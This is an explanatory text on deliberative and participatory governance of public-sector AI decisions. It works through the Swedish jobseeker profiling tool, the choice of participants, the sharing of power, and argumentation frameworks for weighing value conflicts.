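In step 1, he draws up two lists of values. One contains criteria for the AI system, including accuracy, explainability and fairness. The other contains six official principles of the Swedish civil service: democracy, legality, objectivity, free formation of opinion, respect, and efficiency and service. The government had also told the agency to prioritise people furthest from the labour market.

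Step 2 turns up several conflicts. The network seems more accurate than a simple linear model, which adds up the effect of each factor, but the linear model is easier to explain. The network also speeds up decisions, which serves efficiency, but Swedish law requires a clear statement of reasons when a decision significantly affects someone, and caseworkers cannot say exactly why the network reached its result. Finally, definitions of fairness conflict because some groups find work more slowly than others. The agency's own results, with some estimates by Berman and colleagues, show how this looks in practice:

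| Group | Still unemployed after six months: share the tool had judged to need support | In work after six months: share the tool had judged to need support |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Sweden | 54% | about 20% |
| Born abroad | 76% | about 48% |
| With disabilities | 87% | about 79% |
| Young people | 47% | about 19% |

The tool overlooked 46% of the Swedish-born jobseekers who stayed unemployed but only 24% of those born abroad. On that measure it served immigrants better, but it was also more than twice as likely to send immigrants as Swedish-born jobseekers towards help they turned out not to need. No model can equalise every such measure, so the agency has to choose which error it most wants to even out.

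In step 3, de Fine Licht compares the network, which is 68% accurate, with the linear model, which is 66% accurate. Dominance rules out neither, because each is better at something. Supervaluationism doesn't settle it either, because he finds the network better on every reading of "accuracy" and the linear model better on every reading of "legal justification". He then applies maximality and finds that the network appears determinately inferior once legality and democracy count, though he adds that the result is not clear-cut.

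Step 4 is a search for technical improvements. LIME did not solve the explanation problem, but the agency had also tried a more complex model that people could still interpret, a decision tree combined with six linear models. It scored 74%. Conflicts over fairness and over efficiency remain and go on to phase 3.

For step 5 he proposes a committee of jobseekers from different groups, caseworkers, unions, employers, lawyers and technical experts. It would publish its agendas and minutes, hold public hearings and take comments online. In step 6 the committee would settle on a policy, and teams of managers and staff would turn it into rules, such as when a caseworker may overrule the tool. These teams would review the overruled cases each month. In steps 7 and 8, jobseekers could appeal to someone other than the original decision-maker, and outside auditors would check the system.

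The committee would have to argue from the civil service's core values and "not merely efficiency or cost-effectiveness". But efficiency is one of the six official values, so a chair who applied the rule strictly would bias the discussion towards explainability from the start.

A jobseeker on the committee might also have asked why the tool ignored jobseekers' own expectations. The Danish employment service trained a model partly on jobseekers' answers to questions, and their own estimate of how long they would be out of work was the best predictor. The model is a small decision tree with five variables, which a caseworker can show to a jobseeker in full. A Swedish manager defended using only recorded data, and Berman and colleagues acknowledge that people might misreport their prospects to get the decision they want. That worry is reasonable, but the committee could have examined it, along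 with an option missing from the original list.

### Testing the Swedish analysis

On the headline figures, the dominance principle already eliminates the network, because the interpretable model scores higher (74% against 68%) and is easier to follow, making it better on both of the conflicting values. De Fine Licht misses this because in step 3 he compares the network only with the linear model, and the interpretable model enters in step 4, after the elimination is over. He later says that a proper use of the framework might have favoured the interpretable model. The framework would be better if it required agencies to repeat step 3 whenever step 4 produces a new option.

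The headline figures do not measure the same thing, however.

| Option | Reported accuracy | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 68% | Whether the person needed support, judged by having a job after six months |
| Random baseline | 57% | The same |
| Treating everyone as needing support | 82% | The same |
| Linear model | 66% | Predictions of how long the person would be unemployed |
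| Decision tree with six linear models | 74% | Predictions of how long the person would be unemployed |

A model that scores 74% on one task may score more or less than 68% on another. Dominance would remove the network if the interpretable model kept its lead in a fair comparison and was no worse on fairness. No such comparison is available, and the agency's published results for separate groups are for the network.

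The 82% figure is a reason for caution in step 1. Most registered jobseekers do not find work within six months, so a rule that treats everyone as needing support is right far more often than the network. The rule is also fully explainable and treats everyone the same. If accuracy and explainability were the only values, it would beat every system on the network's task. The agency rejects the rule because it has limited money and places, and it sets the tool's cut-offs to fit those limits. The network's real job is therefore to ration support, and "accuracy" does not describe how well it does that. A better measure might be how many extra people find work because of the places they were given. The agency flipped some borderline decisions at random to study effects like this, but Berman and colleagues found no published results.

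They also show that one of de Fine Licht's comparisons is mistaken. He writes that both models did far better than caseworkers, who had 10% accuracy in predicting long-term unemployment. In the earlier study, the 10% is the share of long-term unemployed people whom caseworkers correctly identified. A linear model identified about 60% of them, but it wrongly flagged about 15% of everyone else, compared with 3% for caseworkers. As with the court's cut-off, whether the model or the caseworkers did better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

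This use of maximality introduces a weighting. De Fine Licht finds the network inferior because it lacks "sufficient compensating advantages in accuracy". Calling a two-percentage-point advantage insufficient requires a judgment about how much accuracy is worth relative to legality and democracy, which the elimination rules were supposed to leave open. If the network is more accurate, both models are maximal and both should go to deliberation.

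He could defend the step in two ways. One is to argue that no reasonable person would think two points enough. But he says that they might be, since the tool affects hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. Across 100,000 decisions, two points would mean 2,000 more correct recommendations. The other is to treat legality as a minimum requirement. If a caseworker who relies on the network cannot give the reasons that the law demands, the network is ruled out, however accurate it is. This requires no weighting, but a lawyer or a court would have to say whether a list of four factors counts as a statement of reasons.

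De Fine Licht also suggests that the service might have grounds to keep a less accurate network, because the government had told agencies to adopt AI and a linear model might not count as AI. This reason is on neither of his lists from step 1. If it influenced the service, it should have been listed there so that a jobseeker could ask why it mattered.

All this casts doubt on the main question de Fine Licht wants the committee to consider: whether to prefer a slightly more accurate network or a more explainable model. The agency should first test every model on the same past jobseekers, with the same target and the same number of places. If the more explainable model is also the more accurate one, the conflict was what Whittlestone and colleagues call a false dilemma. The committee could then spend its time on the fairness figures, where the conflict is real.

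### Choosing which decisions to open

A team makes hundreds of choices while it builds a model, too many for a committee to deliberate about them all, and de Fine Licht's framework gives little guidance on which ones deserve a public discussion. *The ‘Values in Modelling’ Framework for Patient and Public Involvement* (Harvard, Carter and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, developed for health economics, that addresses this question directly.

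The team and its outside participants first discuss the ethical issues in the project. The modellers then sort the coming decisions into four types. A decision is pivotal if the best choice is uncertain, if it could change the results a lot, or if people are likely to disagree about it. An opaque decision is hard to explain to non-specialists. A guideline decision can be settled by existing scientific standards. An informant decision needs information from particular people because nobody has collected systematic evidence. The team leader labels each decision "open" or "closed" based on its type and the time available. Everyone deliberates about the open decisions. The modellers make the closed ones, either by following a recognised standard or by deciding alone and saying so. At the end, the team reports which decisions it opened and who had the most power over them.

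The framework was first used on a model of asthma rather than an AI system. The team wanted to estimate whether air filters are a cost-effective way to prevent and manage the disease. It invited four people with asthma and a government air quality specialist, who left early. The team's leader opened five decisions to the participants. For one, she had planned to measure how smoke affects asthma by counting prescriptions of salbutamol, a drug people inhale to relieve symptoms. The participants pointed out that an inhaler lasts a long time, that they keep spares and that families share them, so someone could have a bad week of smoke without collecting a new one. The team switched to scores from a standard asthma questionnaire. On another decision, the participants persuaded the modellers to include several delays between smoke and emergency department visits, instead of the single delay they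 had been inclined to assume.

These are real changes, though the team judged them to be improvements without asking outsiders. The five open decisions were a very small share of the total. Harvard and colleagues found it hard to identify pivotal decisions because almost any choice might qualify. The framework does not require the leader to ask participants which decisions they would like to open. One participant reported not knowing enough about the closed decisions to say whether any should have been open. Publishing a list of closed decisions, with a sentence on what each could change, would partly address this problem.

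In the Swedish case, where to put the cut-offs between the three results is the most obvious candidate for an open decision. Moving a cut-off can turn a jobseeker's acceptance into a refusal even though nothing about that person has changed. Yet Berman and colleagues found no mention of the cut-offs in decision letters, on the agency's website or in the caseworker manuals they read. De Fine Licht's example questions for the committee don't mention them either.

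### Keeping the arguments

*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) offers a framework for policymakers deciding whether and how to regulate an AI system. It puts more emphasis than the other two on the written record each stage should produce. In the first stage, the coordinative space, officials and representatives of the other groups agree on the scope, the participants, the standards of evidence and what to do if they can't reach consensus. In the communicative space, a wider group judges how the system would affect people's capabilities and opportunities in areas such as health, education and work. They rate these effects in words, from "clearly constrains" to "clearly enables", rather than with scores. In the decision space, facilitators check that everyone followed the rules before the decision-makers close the matter.

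The communicative stage produces an argument log, a structured record of the arguments, judgements and counter-judgements. Where ordinary minutes might record that the committee "discussed accuracy", a log entry might record that the agency's analyst defended the network as two points more accurate, that a caseworker replied that the two figures measured different things, and that nobody answered her. A later reader can then see the gap in the case for the network. Participants can also use the log to check whether anyone dealt with their point. That would have helped one person in the asthma project, who found it difficult to tell whether their input had affected some of the decisions.

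In Fourie's design, decision-makers combine the judgements under rules agreed at the start, record any dissent and publish a report that includes unresolved disagreements. Because a log does not oblige anyone to act on it, they could still decide against the better arguments, but they would have to put that decision in writing.

### What a decision record should contain

Each of these frameworks supplies part of a good decision record. De Fine Licht wants an "ethical audit trail" that names the values the agency refused to compromise, the conflicts it faced and how it justified resolving them as it did. Harvard and colleagues add the closed decisions and who held power, and Fourie adds the arguments and the dissent. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants from the Alan Turing Institute, adds a timetable. Its template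 for assessing an AI project's effects has spaces for the date, the team members involved and the outsiders consulted. The team fills it in at the design stage, checks it again once the model has been trained and tested, and sets a date for reassessing the system in use, which should be sooner if the possible effect on people is greater.

Together they suggest the following contents. The examples show what a record for the Swedish tool might have said.

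| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agency decided, when, and who had the final say | Use of a profiling tool for Prepare and Match, approved by a named director |
| Who took part, who else the agency consulted and who was missing | Caseworkers and jobseekers took part, but nobody under 25 did |
| What each value means, how the agency measured it and which values were not negotiable | "Accuracy" is the share of correct judgements about who needs support; every refusal must have lawful reasons |
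| The options, including not using AI, and why each one failed or survived | Three models, a questionnaire like the Danish one, and caseworkers alone |
| The evidence and its weaknesses | The models predict different things, so the agency will test them again on one task |
| Closed decisions, with the reason for closing each | Engineers chose the training settings, which have little effect on who gets help |
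| The arguments and the replies to them | The log, including objections that nobody answered |
| The value priority: what gives way, and how far | The agency accepts up to two points less accuracy for reasons that a caseworker can explain |
| How the group decided, and the minority's reasons | Nine votes to four, with a statement from the four |
| How to challenge the decision, and when the agency will review it | A contact address, a review after a year, and an earlier one if the cut-offs move |

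The entry on the value priority should state an amount wherever possible, such as a limit of two points, so that people can check it against the next test. "We balanced accuracy and explainability" would fit any of the Swedish models, so nobody could show that the agency had broken its commitment.

Some information may have to stay out of the public version. The Swedish agency withheld details of its model from researchers because it feared that people would manipulate their answers or attack the system. An agency with such a reason can state in the record what it has withheld and why, and name an independent person who has seen it. The agency also needs to keep the data behind its figures. When Berman and colleagues asked the employment service for more detailed results, it told them it had not saved the original data, so they had to estimate from rounded figures how often the tool wrongly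 judged people to need support.

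## Who takes part, and how much power do they get?

Somebody has to choose the participants before a decision record can list them. A person may have a claim to a seat because the decision affects them, because they know something relevant, or because they belong to the public on whose behalf the decision-makers act. These grounds pick out different people, even for a single system. For example, the city choosing between a simpler model and a points system for allocating public housing might have 400,000 adult residents, 8,000 of whom are on the waiting list.

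| Ground for a seat | Who gets one | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|
| Being affected | Applicants, and people likely to apply later | Most taxpayers |
| Relevant knowledge | Caseworkers, statisticians, housing lawyers, applicants whom an earlier system wrongly rejected | Most applicants and most residents |
| Belonging to the public | Any adult resident | Families elsewhere who hope to move to the city |

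Affected people have a strong claim to take part because they live with the consequences, but it is hard to say who counts as affected. The decision affects every taxpayer a little, and whom it affects most depends on the options. If one version of the points system rewards years of residence, recent arrivals have a lot to lose, but nobody would think to invite them until somebody proposed that version.

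Relevant knowledge gives people a narrower claim to take part. A caseworker who has watched applicants fill in the forms can improve the decision, but, like the medical experts, she has no special authority over values.

Residents in general have a claim because the city spends their money and acts in their name. But a panel of 50 drawn purely by lot would include only one person from the waiting list on average, and would have a 36% chance of including none. A company may not even know who its public is. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, raises the problem that one lab's technology may affect several publics in different regions.

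The city could choose participants on different grounds for different tasks. Applicants could help frame the question, caseworkers and statisticians could give evidence, and a panel of residents could make the choice. Applicants might still object that strangers were deciding how they get a home.

### Mapping the stakeholders

*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) offers a method for finding people who are affected or have relevant knowledge. The project team first chooses the values at stake, breaks each into criteria, and decides what evidence would show whether the system meets them. It then maps the stakeholders and works out how to present the evidence to each group.

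The map sorts people by the kind of knowledge they have (theory, practical skill or personal experience) and by what that knowledge concerns (machine learning, the subject area or the wider social setting). That gives nine combinations, which Yurrita and colleagues reduce to four groups. They illustrate the method with an imaginary system that accepts or refuses life insurance applications based on each applicant's job, insurance history, medical details and family medical history. Explainability conflicts with privacy here because some explanation methods compare the applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's records.

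| Group | What they want to know | How they learn about explainability | How they learn about privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whether the system works and how to improve it | A tool that shows which changes to an application would reverse a refusal | A datasheet on how the team collected and prepared the data |
| Auditors | Whether the system complies with the law | The same tool | The same datasheet |
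| Doctors and an insurance expert | Whether they can trust the results and act on them | Plain answers to "why?", "why not?" and "what would have to change?" | No suitable method found |
| People the system makes decisions about | Whether a decision is fair, how to contest it and how the system uses their data | The same plain answers | Icons and an interactive dashboard |

The gap in the table is unfortunate because doctors are well placed to notice which details in a medical record would identify a patient. The different formats also create an inequality, because developers and auditors can test the model themselves while applicants get answers that someone else has prepared. Letting applicants ask the auditors to run tests for them would partly remedy this.

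The map can also leave out people who are not applicants. An applicant's relatives have an interest in privacy because the system uses their medical history, and whoever would receive the insurance money has an interest in the decision. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) is about people like these, whose relationship to a system is indirect. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their framework across different cases, and that giving people suitable information does not resolve a conflict between values.

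Researchers often start with whoever they can reach. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 AI projects and interviewed five researchers about how they found participants. Researchers usually did the recruiting themselves, most often through organisations such as charities, and all five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. One also made cold calls, because people who stay within their own networks end up "talking to the same people with the same interests". Another left out a whole group of stakeholders because the approvals might have added years to the study, and regretted it.

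### Drawing a panel by lot

If the city wants residents in general to decide, it can choose a mini-public by lot. The difficulty is that most people turn down the invitation, and those who accept are often better educated than the rest. Organisers therefore usually hold a stratified lottery, in which each part of the population gets a fixed number of seats. With invented numbers, it might work like this:

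1. The city defines the population as all its adult residents.
2. It invites 10,000 of them at random, and 400 volunteer and give their age and education.
3. It uses census figures to set quotas for a panel of 40.
4. It draws names at random until it has filled each quota.
5. It draws reserves in the same way, to replace people who drop out.

| | Share of city's adults | Volunteers | Expected seats without quotas | Seats with quotas | Each volunteer's chance with quotas |
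|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a degree | 30% | 240 | 24 | 12 | 5% |
| No degree | 70% | 160 | 16 | 28 | 17.5% |

If the 10,000 invitations went to 3,000 graduates and 7,000 other people, the quotas give 12 seats to the graduates and 28 to the others, which is 0.4% of each group. Volunteers without a degree are three and a half times as likely to get a seat as graduate volunteers. This can look unfair, but it makes up for the lower rate at which people without a degree volunteer.

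Quotas only correct for the characteristics that organisers measure. The 9,600 people who didn't volunteer may trust the city less than the 400 who did, and balancing the panel by education won't fix that. Separate quotas for age and education can also leave a group underrepresented. If half the seats must go to people under 40, the panel could fill them with all 12 of its graduates and only 8 people without a degree, even though young people without a degree may be the residents most likely to need public housing. The city can set a quota for this group too, as long as enough of them volunteer.

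A proportional quota would give people on the waiting list 0.8 of a seat. The city could reserve eight seats for them, which would ensure that the panel heard from several applicants but give them ten times their proportional share of the votes. That may well be justified, since they have far more at stake than other residents, but the panel would no longer resemble the city. The city should say so in the decision record and explain its choice.

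### Fishkin's trilemma

The American political scientist James Fishkin argues that three democratic ideals are very hard to achieve together: political equality, deliberation and mass participation, by which he means the inclusion of everyone. A serious attempt to achieve any two tends to undermine the third.

If the city held a referendum on the housing system, it could include every adult and count every vote equally. Few voters would study the two systems, though, because one vote in 400,000 is very unlikely to change the result. If it held open meetings, anyone could come and discuss the options, but the people who came would probably have more free time and confidence than most applicants. A panel chosen by lot can treat people roughly equally and deliberate for several weekends, but it leaves out all but 40 of the 400,000 adults.

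Combining methods makes the trilemma less severe. A panel could study the two systems and write a page of arguments for every voter to read before a referendum. Voters would then be better informed, though most would still not have deliberated. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting a panel decide alone, because everyone else would have to defer to people they did not choose, after a discussion they did not join. Her objection is strongest when the panel's decision is final, so the city also has to decide how much power to give the panel.

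### From being heard to deciding

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or correct their opinions. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people may hear and be heard but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people real power over the decision.

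The ladder was about city planning, but it also fits AI projects well. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* cites a review by Corbett and colleagues that found many papers trying to "fix" participants' opinions, which resembles the ladder's therapy rung. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many current initiatives on the tokenistic middle rungs, including user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports that create no enforceable right to influence anything.

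The ladder does not say exactly which powers change hands. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, address this with six "Democracy Levels", modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Each level after the first gives a democratic process another job that previously belonged to a single authority, such as a company or a regulator. Here are the levels applied to the housing decision:

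| Level | What the democratic process does | What happens in the city |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The housing department chooses a system |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel recommends the points system, and the department decides what to do with the advice |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel writes the rules, which take effect unless the city vetoes or amends them on grounds it set in advance |
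| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The city must carry out the rules unless an agreed process finds them unworkable |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A new panel meets whenever the city wants to change the system or its error rates pass a set limit |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies that check one another decide when panels meet, how they work and what they can rule on |

The step from L1 to L2 is large in practice, because the department can ignore the panel at L1 by doing nothing, but at L2 it has to act publicly to stop the panel's rules.

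The levels show who decides within a remit, but not who wrote the remit. Mouffe's objection therefore still applies, because a panel with a binding vote has little power if it can only choose between the simpler model and the points system. A panel at L1 that can choose its own subject might achieve more.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that more power is dangerous if the process is poor, because the authority may bind itself to a bad decision. So they also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the public accepts the process. A body can have power without being representative. For example, they place the binding decisions that Meta's Oversight Board makes about individual posts at L4, but the board was not designed to represent the public. Its advice on broader policy is not binding and counts as L1.

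They think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision harms or benefits outsiders who cannot easily avoid its effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the expense. The housing system meets these conditions, since most applicants have nowhere else to go. However, residents can vote out their councillors but not a panel. L2 therefore seems a sensible limit for most elected councils, because councillors keep a veto and must answer for using it. This objection to binding panel decisions is weaker in a private company, whose managers the public never elected.

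### What participants in AI projects could decide

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, studied 80 research papers about AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. They sorted the projects into four modes: consulting people about their preferences, including them in discussions of preset options, collaborating with them on designs, and letting them own the process and its outcome. Most of the projects only consulted people.

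| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input into the model, such as its features, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |
| Project leaders identified and chose the participants | 74 |
| The team engaged the same participants more than once | 18 |
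| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |

Decision thresholds determine how many defendants a court labels high risk, or how many jobseekers the Swedish tool turns away. In at least nine out of ten projects, participants therefore had no say over the most consequential value priorities. The zero is less informative than it looks because, as Delgado and colleagues note, all of these were AI projects by definition, and a team that participants had persuaded to abandon AI might never have written a paper that met the inclusion criteria.

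The interviews suggest that most researchers wanted to do more. They blamed managers' targets, short funding periods and pressure to publish. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Some teams saved time by using stand-ins. Teachers stood in for children, and in one project actors played patients to help design a health counselling bot. Other teams trained a model on participants' preferences and let it vote on their behalf. Such a model can soon be out of date. In one such project, many people's priorities changed considerably while the researchers were still asking about them.

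*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects. The most common types were community-led projects (39), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22), and only 6 were public consultations. People helped define the problem in 85 of the projects (65%), whereas only 10% of the projects in Delgado and colleagues' earlier count let people shape the system's scope and purpose.

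Mushkani included a project only if public documents described some way for participants to influence decisions, so the catalogue excludes much of the weak consultation that Delgado and colleagues counted. The two figures therefore do not show that participants gained power between 2023 and 2026. Mushkani also warns that the catalogue is not a census and that projects documented in English were easier to find. Both studies found that participants seldom influence the model itself. Mushkani found participation in model training in 16 projects and in model development in 9.

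### Participation as cover and as free work

Weak participation may be worse than none if an organisation uses it to defend a decision it has already made. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns AI researchers against this "participation-washing". The paper compares it with urban planning, where cities have begun to require workshops before approving a project, but experts can hold the workshop and ignore what people say.

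Involving people without giving them power has a long history. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) describe how British colonial administrators in the 1920s governed through local chiefs, which made colonial rule look participatory while obliging people to obey it. They also quote Arnstein's view that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Such participation helps those in charge because they can claim to have considered every side.

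A binding duty to respond is the most direct remedy. Before the first meeting, the city would publish what it had already decided and what was still open. Afterwards it would have to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, with reasons for any refusal, and an outside body would check that it had done so. Officials could still reject every recommendation, so participants should be free to publish their own account and to say that they do not endorse the result. That would make it harder for the city to present their participation as support.

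The other complaint is that participation can be unpaid work. Sloane and colleagues point out that people already improve AI systems without meaning to, for example when they classify photos to prove to a website that they are human. Paid work can be almost as invisible, because research teams often fail to mention the workers when they publish the finished product. Birhane and colleagues note that more than 49,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the images in ImageNet, a dataset of about 14 million pictures used to train image-recognition systems. These workers had no say in what anyone built with the dataset.

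Sloane and colleagues want organisations to treat participation as work, which means asking for consent, offering a way to opt out and paying those who take part. Payment also affects who can come, because a cleaner who loses a day's wages is less likely to attend than a salaried professional. A researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues said that community organisations also need money for their staff and for the extra work of coordination.

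But payment only deals with the labour, and a company can pay people well and still ignore them. Sloane and colleagues also argue that consultation loses its value as a product spreads. Patients in one hospital might help design a diagnostic tool that the developer then sells to 200 other hospitals, whose patients nobody has consulted. Sloane and colleagues would like developers to budget for further participation as a product expands, though they doubt that companies under pressure to grow will do it.

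### Who gets heard in the room

Members of a well-paid panel with a binding vote can still have unequal influence over each other. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that people do not listen to everyone equally, however good the arguments are. She drew on studies of American juries, in which men tended to speak more than women and jurors tended to pick leaders of higher social status. Calls for calm, rational discussion can make this worse, because they give confident speakers a reason to dismiss people who sound angry or talk about their own lives.

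The political theorist Iris Marion Young used the term internal exclusion for cases where people are included in a discussion but the others do not take what they say seriously. Suppose an applicant tells the housing panel that she spent three years in a hostel because an earlier system had the wrong date of birth for her son. A statistician replies that the error rate was only 2%. Both statements may be true and relevant, but the statistician's sounds more like an argument. Young wanted stories and emotional speech to count in deliberation alongside formal argument. Sanders proposed making room for testimony, in which people state their own perspective without first having to find common ground.

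AI adds a technical vocabulary that few applicants know. Some of the teams that Delgado and colleagues studied used design specialists to mediate between participants and engineers. This helped people follow the discussion but kept the two groups apart. One project member said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all". A mediator who passes on only some of what people say has a good deal of power, so engineers should hear at least part of the discussion directly.

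A good facilitator can reduce these inequalities by collecting written views before anyone speaks, limiting how long each person talks, using small groups and asking experts to explain their terms. But a facilitator cannot make participants believe one another, so the applicant from the hostel may get her full five minutes without persuading anyone.

Separate meetings can help with that. People from the waiting list could meet first, discover that several of them had suffered similar errors, and choose who will present the problem to the full panel. An error that might have sounded like one person's bad luck would then look like part of a pattern. The philosopher Nancy Fraser has defended such spaces, where members of weaker groups can work out their interests away from the people who usually dominate them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned that groups of like-minded people tend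 to become more extreme, which is a good reason to add a joint session afterwards rather than skip the separate one.

An applicant still depends on the city for a home, so she may keep quiet if she thinks that criticism could lose her a place on the list. The city should therefore hire an independent facilitator and guarantee in writing that the staff who handle applications will never see who said what.

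## How can arguments about values be written down and tested?

In a long meeting, a good objection can go unanswered because somebody changes the subject. An argument log preserves the objection, but a reader still has to work out which claim it challenged and whether the decision depended on that claim. Argumentation theorists have developed tools for this. Some need only pen and paper, and others let a computer check which arguments are still acceptable given the objections to them.

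### Breaking an argument into parts

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a six-part layout for everyday arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The table applies the layout to the Swedish jobseeker tool.

| Part | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the speaker wants others to accept | The service should use an interpretable model |
| Grounds | The facts in support | Caseworkers cannot say exactly why the network reached a result |
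| Warrant | The principle that links the grounds to the claim | An agency that refuses someone help must be able to give its reasons |
| Backing | The support for that principle | Swedish law requires a clear statement of reasons for significant decisions |
| Qualifier | How firmly the speaker holds the claim | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | The conditions under which the claim would fail | Unless a list of the main factors counts as a statement of reasons |

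People often leave the warrant unstated, and it often contains the value judgment. A manager might accept that caseworkers cannot explain the network's results and still want to use it, because she thinks a refusal only has to be correct. More evidence about the network will not change her mind. Another might accept the warrant but think the tool's list of factors satisfies it. Whether the list does satisfy it is a question for a lawyer.

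The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton collected argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument. Each has a list of critical questions to ask about the argument, which Toulmin's layout lacks. Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, gives a scheme for arguments about what to do: in circumstances S, action A will have effect E, which achieves goal G and so promotes value V. An argument for the network could be written this way: when the service has too few places for everyone (S), using the network (A) will identify more of the people who need support (E), so more places will go to them (G), which promotes accuracy (V). Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, point out that a scheme like this can connect an argument to the value behind it.

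In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon describes five ways to attack an argument for an action.

| Objection | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The circumstances are different | The service has enough places for everyone | Evidence |
| The action would not promote the value | The network predicts no better than chance | Evidence |
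| Another action would also promote the value | An interpretable model is at least as accurate | Evidence |
| The value is not worth promoting here | Everyone has a right to support, so nobody should be predicting who needs it | A judgment about values |
| Another action would promote a more important value | An interpretable model lets staff give lawful reasons | A judgment about values |

A chair could go through these objections for each proposal and note which ones people raise. Modgil cites the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who argue that people reasoning alone tend to look for support for what they already believe, and reason better when they have to answer others. If they are right, someone other than the proposer should ask the questions.

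### Drawing the attacks as a graph

With a dozen arguments on the table, it gets hard to see which of them still stand. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a way to calculate this. His framework has only two ingredients, a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Drawn as an argument graph, each argument is a point and each attack is an arrow. What the arguments are about plays no part in the calculation, which uses four definitions:

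1. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself.
2. An argument X is acceptable with respect to a set if, for every argument Y that attacks X, some member of the set attacks Y.
3. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and all its members are acceptable with respect to it.
4. A preferred extension is an admissible set that would stop being admissible if anyone made it larger.

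A preferred extension is therefore a consistent position that someone could defend against every objection on the graph. The three arguments about the sentencing tool are that the court should use it because it predicts well, that the court should not use it because its inputs are secret, and that an auditor could inspect the inputs. The argument for using the tool is not admissible alone, because it does not answer the objection about secrecy. The auditor argument is admissible alone, because nothing attacks it, but it is not a preferred extension, because someone could add the argument for using the tool and still defend both. Those two arguments together form the only preferred extension.

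If the arrows never form a loop, anyone can find the answer by hand by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, crossing out the arguments those ones attack, and repeating until none are left. Loops are harder to resolve. Most value conflicts look at first like two arguments that attack each other, with nothing else attacking either. In that case there are two preferred extensions with one argument in each, and Dung's theory gives no reason to choose between them.

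### Letting values decide which attacks succeed

Bench-Capon uses a dispute over taxes to illustrate the problem. Some people want to raise taxes to promote equality, and others want to lower them to encourage enterprise. Both sides can agree that equality and enterprise are good, and agree on what each policy would do, but still disagree about which value matters more. Bench-Capon added to Dung's graph the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's idea that an argument's strength depends on the audience's values.

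In Bench-Capon's version, each argument promotes one value, and an audience is a person or group identified by how it ranks the values. Argument X defeats argument Y for an audience if and only if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's. An attack therefore fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value, but succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between their values. To find an audience's position, one deletes the attacks that fail for it and applies Dung's definitions to the rest. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience should accept it, subjectively acceptable if only some should, and indefensible if none should.

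Suppose the Swedish employment service starts with two arguments:

- A (accuracy): use the neural network, because it is right more often than the linear model.
- B (legality): use an interpretable model, so that staff can state the grounds for a refusal.

Arguments A and B attack each other because the service will use only one model. People who rank accuracy first accept A, since its attack on B succeeds and B's attack on it fails. The results are reversed for people who rank legality first, so they accept B. If someone cannot rank the two values, both attacks succeed, and accepting either argument is defensible. The graph cannot settle a choice between incommensurable options unless somebody adds another argument.

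Now a statistician adds one:

- C (accuracy): another interpretable model is more accurate than the network.

C attacks A, and nothing attacks C. Both A and C promote accuracy, so the attack succeeds for every audience. With A defeated, B has no remaining attacker. People should therefore accept B and C whether they put accuracy first, put legality first or cannot decide. They can choose a model without agreeing on which value matters more. The apparent dispute about values depended on the factual assumption that no interpretable model could match the network.

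In the Swedish case, though, the accuracy figures for the two models came from different prediction tasks, so someone could attack C with a fourth argument. Bench-Capon handles factual arguments by treating fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because rejecting a fact for the sake of a value would be "wishful thinking".

- D (fact): the two figures measure different things, so they do not show which model is more accurate.

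Suppose the service then tests both models on the same task, and the interpretable one wins. That gives a fifth argument, which attacks D:

- E (fact): a test on one task puts the interpretable model ahead.

| Arguments on the graph | Accepted by people who put accuracy first | Accepted by people who put legality first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A, B and C | B and C | B and C |
| A, B, C and D | A and D | B and D |
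| A, B, C, D and E | B, C and E | B, C and E |

People who put legality first accept B in every row, so the test matters only to those who put accuracy first. If the network had won the test, the two groups would still disagree, but then only about values. The graph therefore helps separate disputes about facts from disputes about values.

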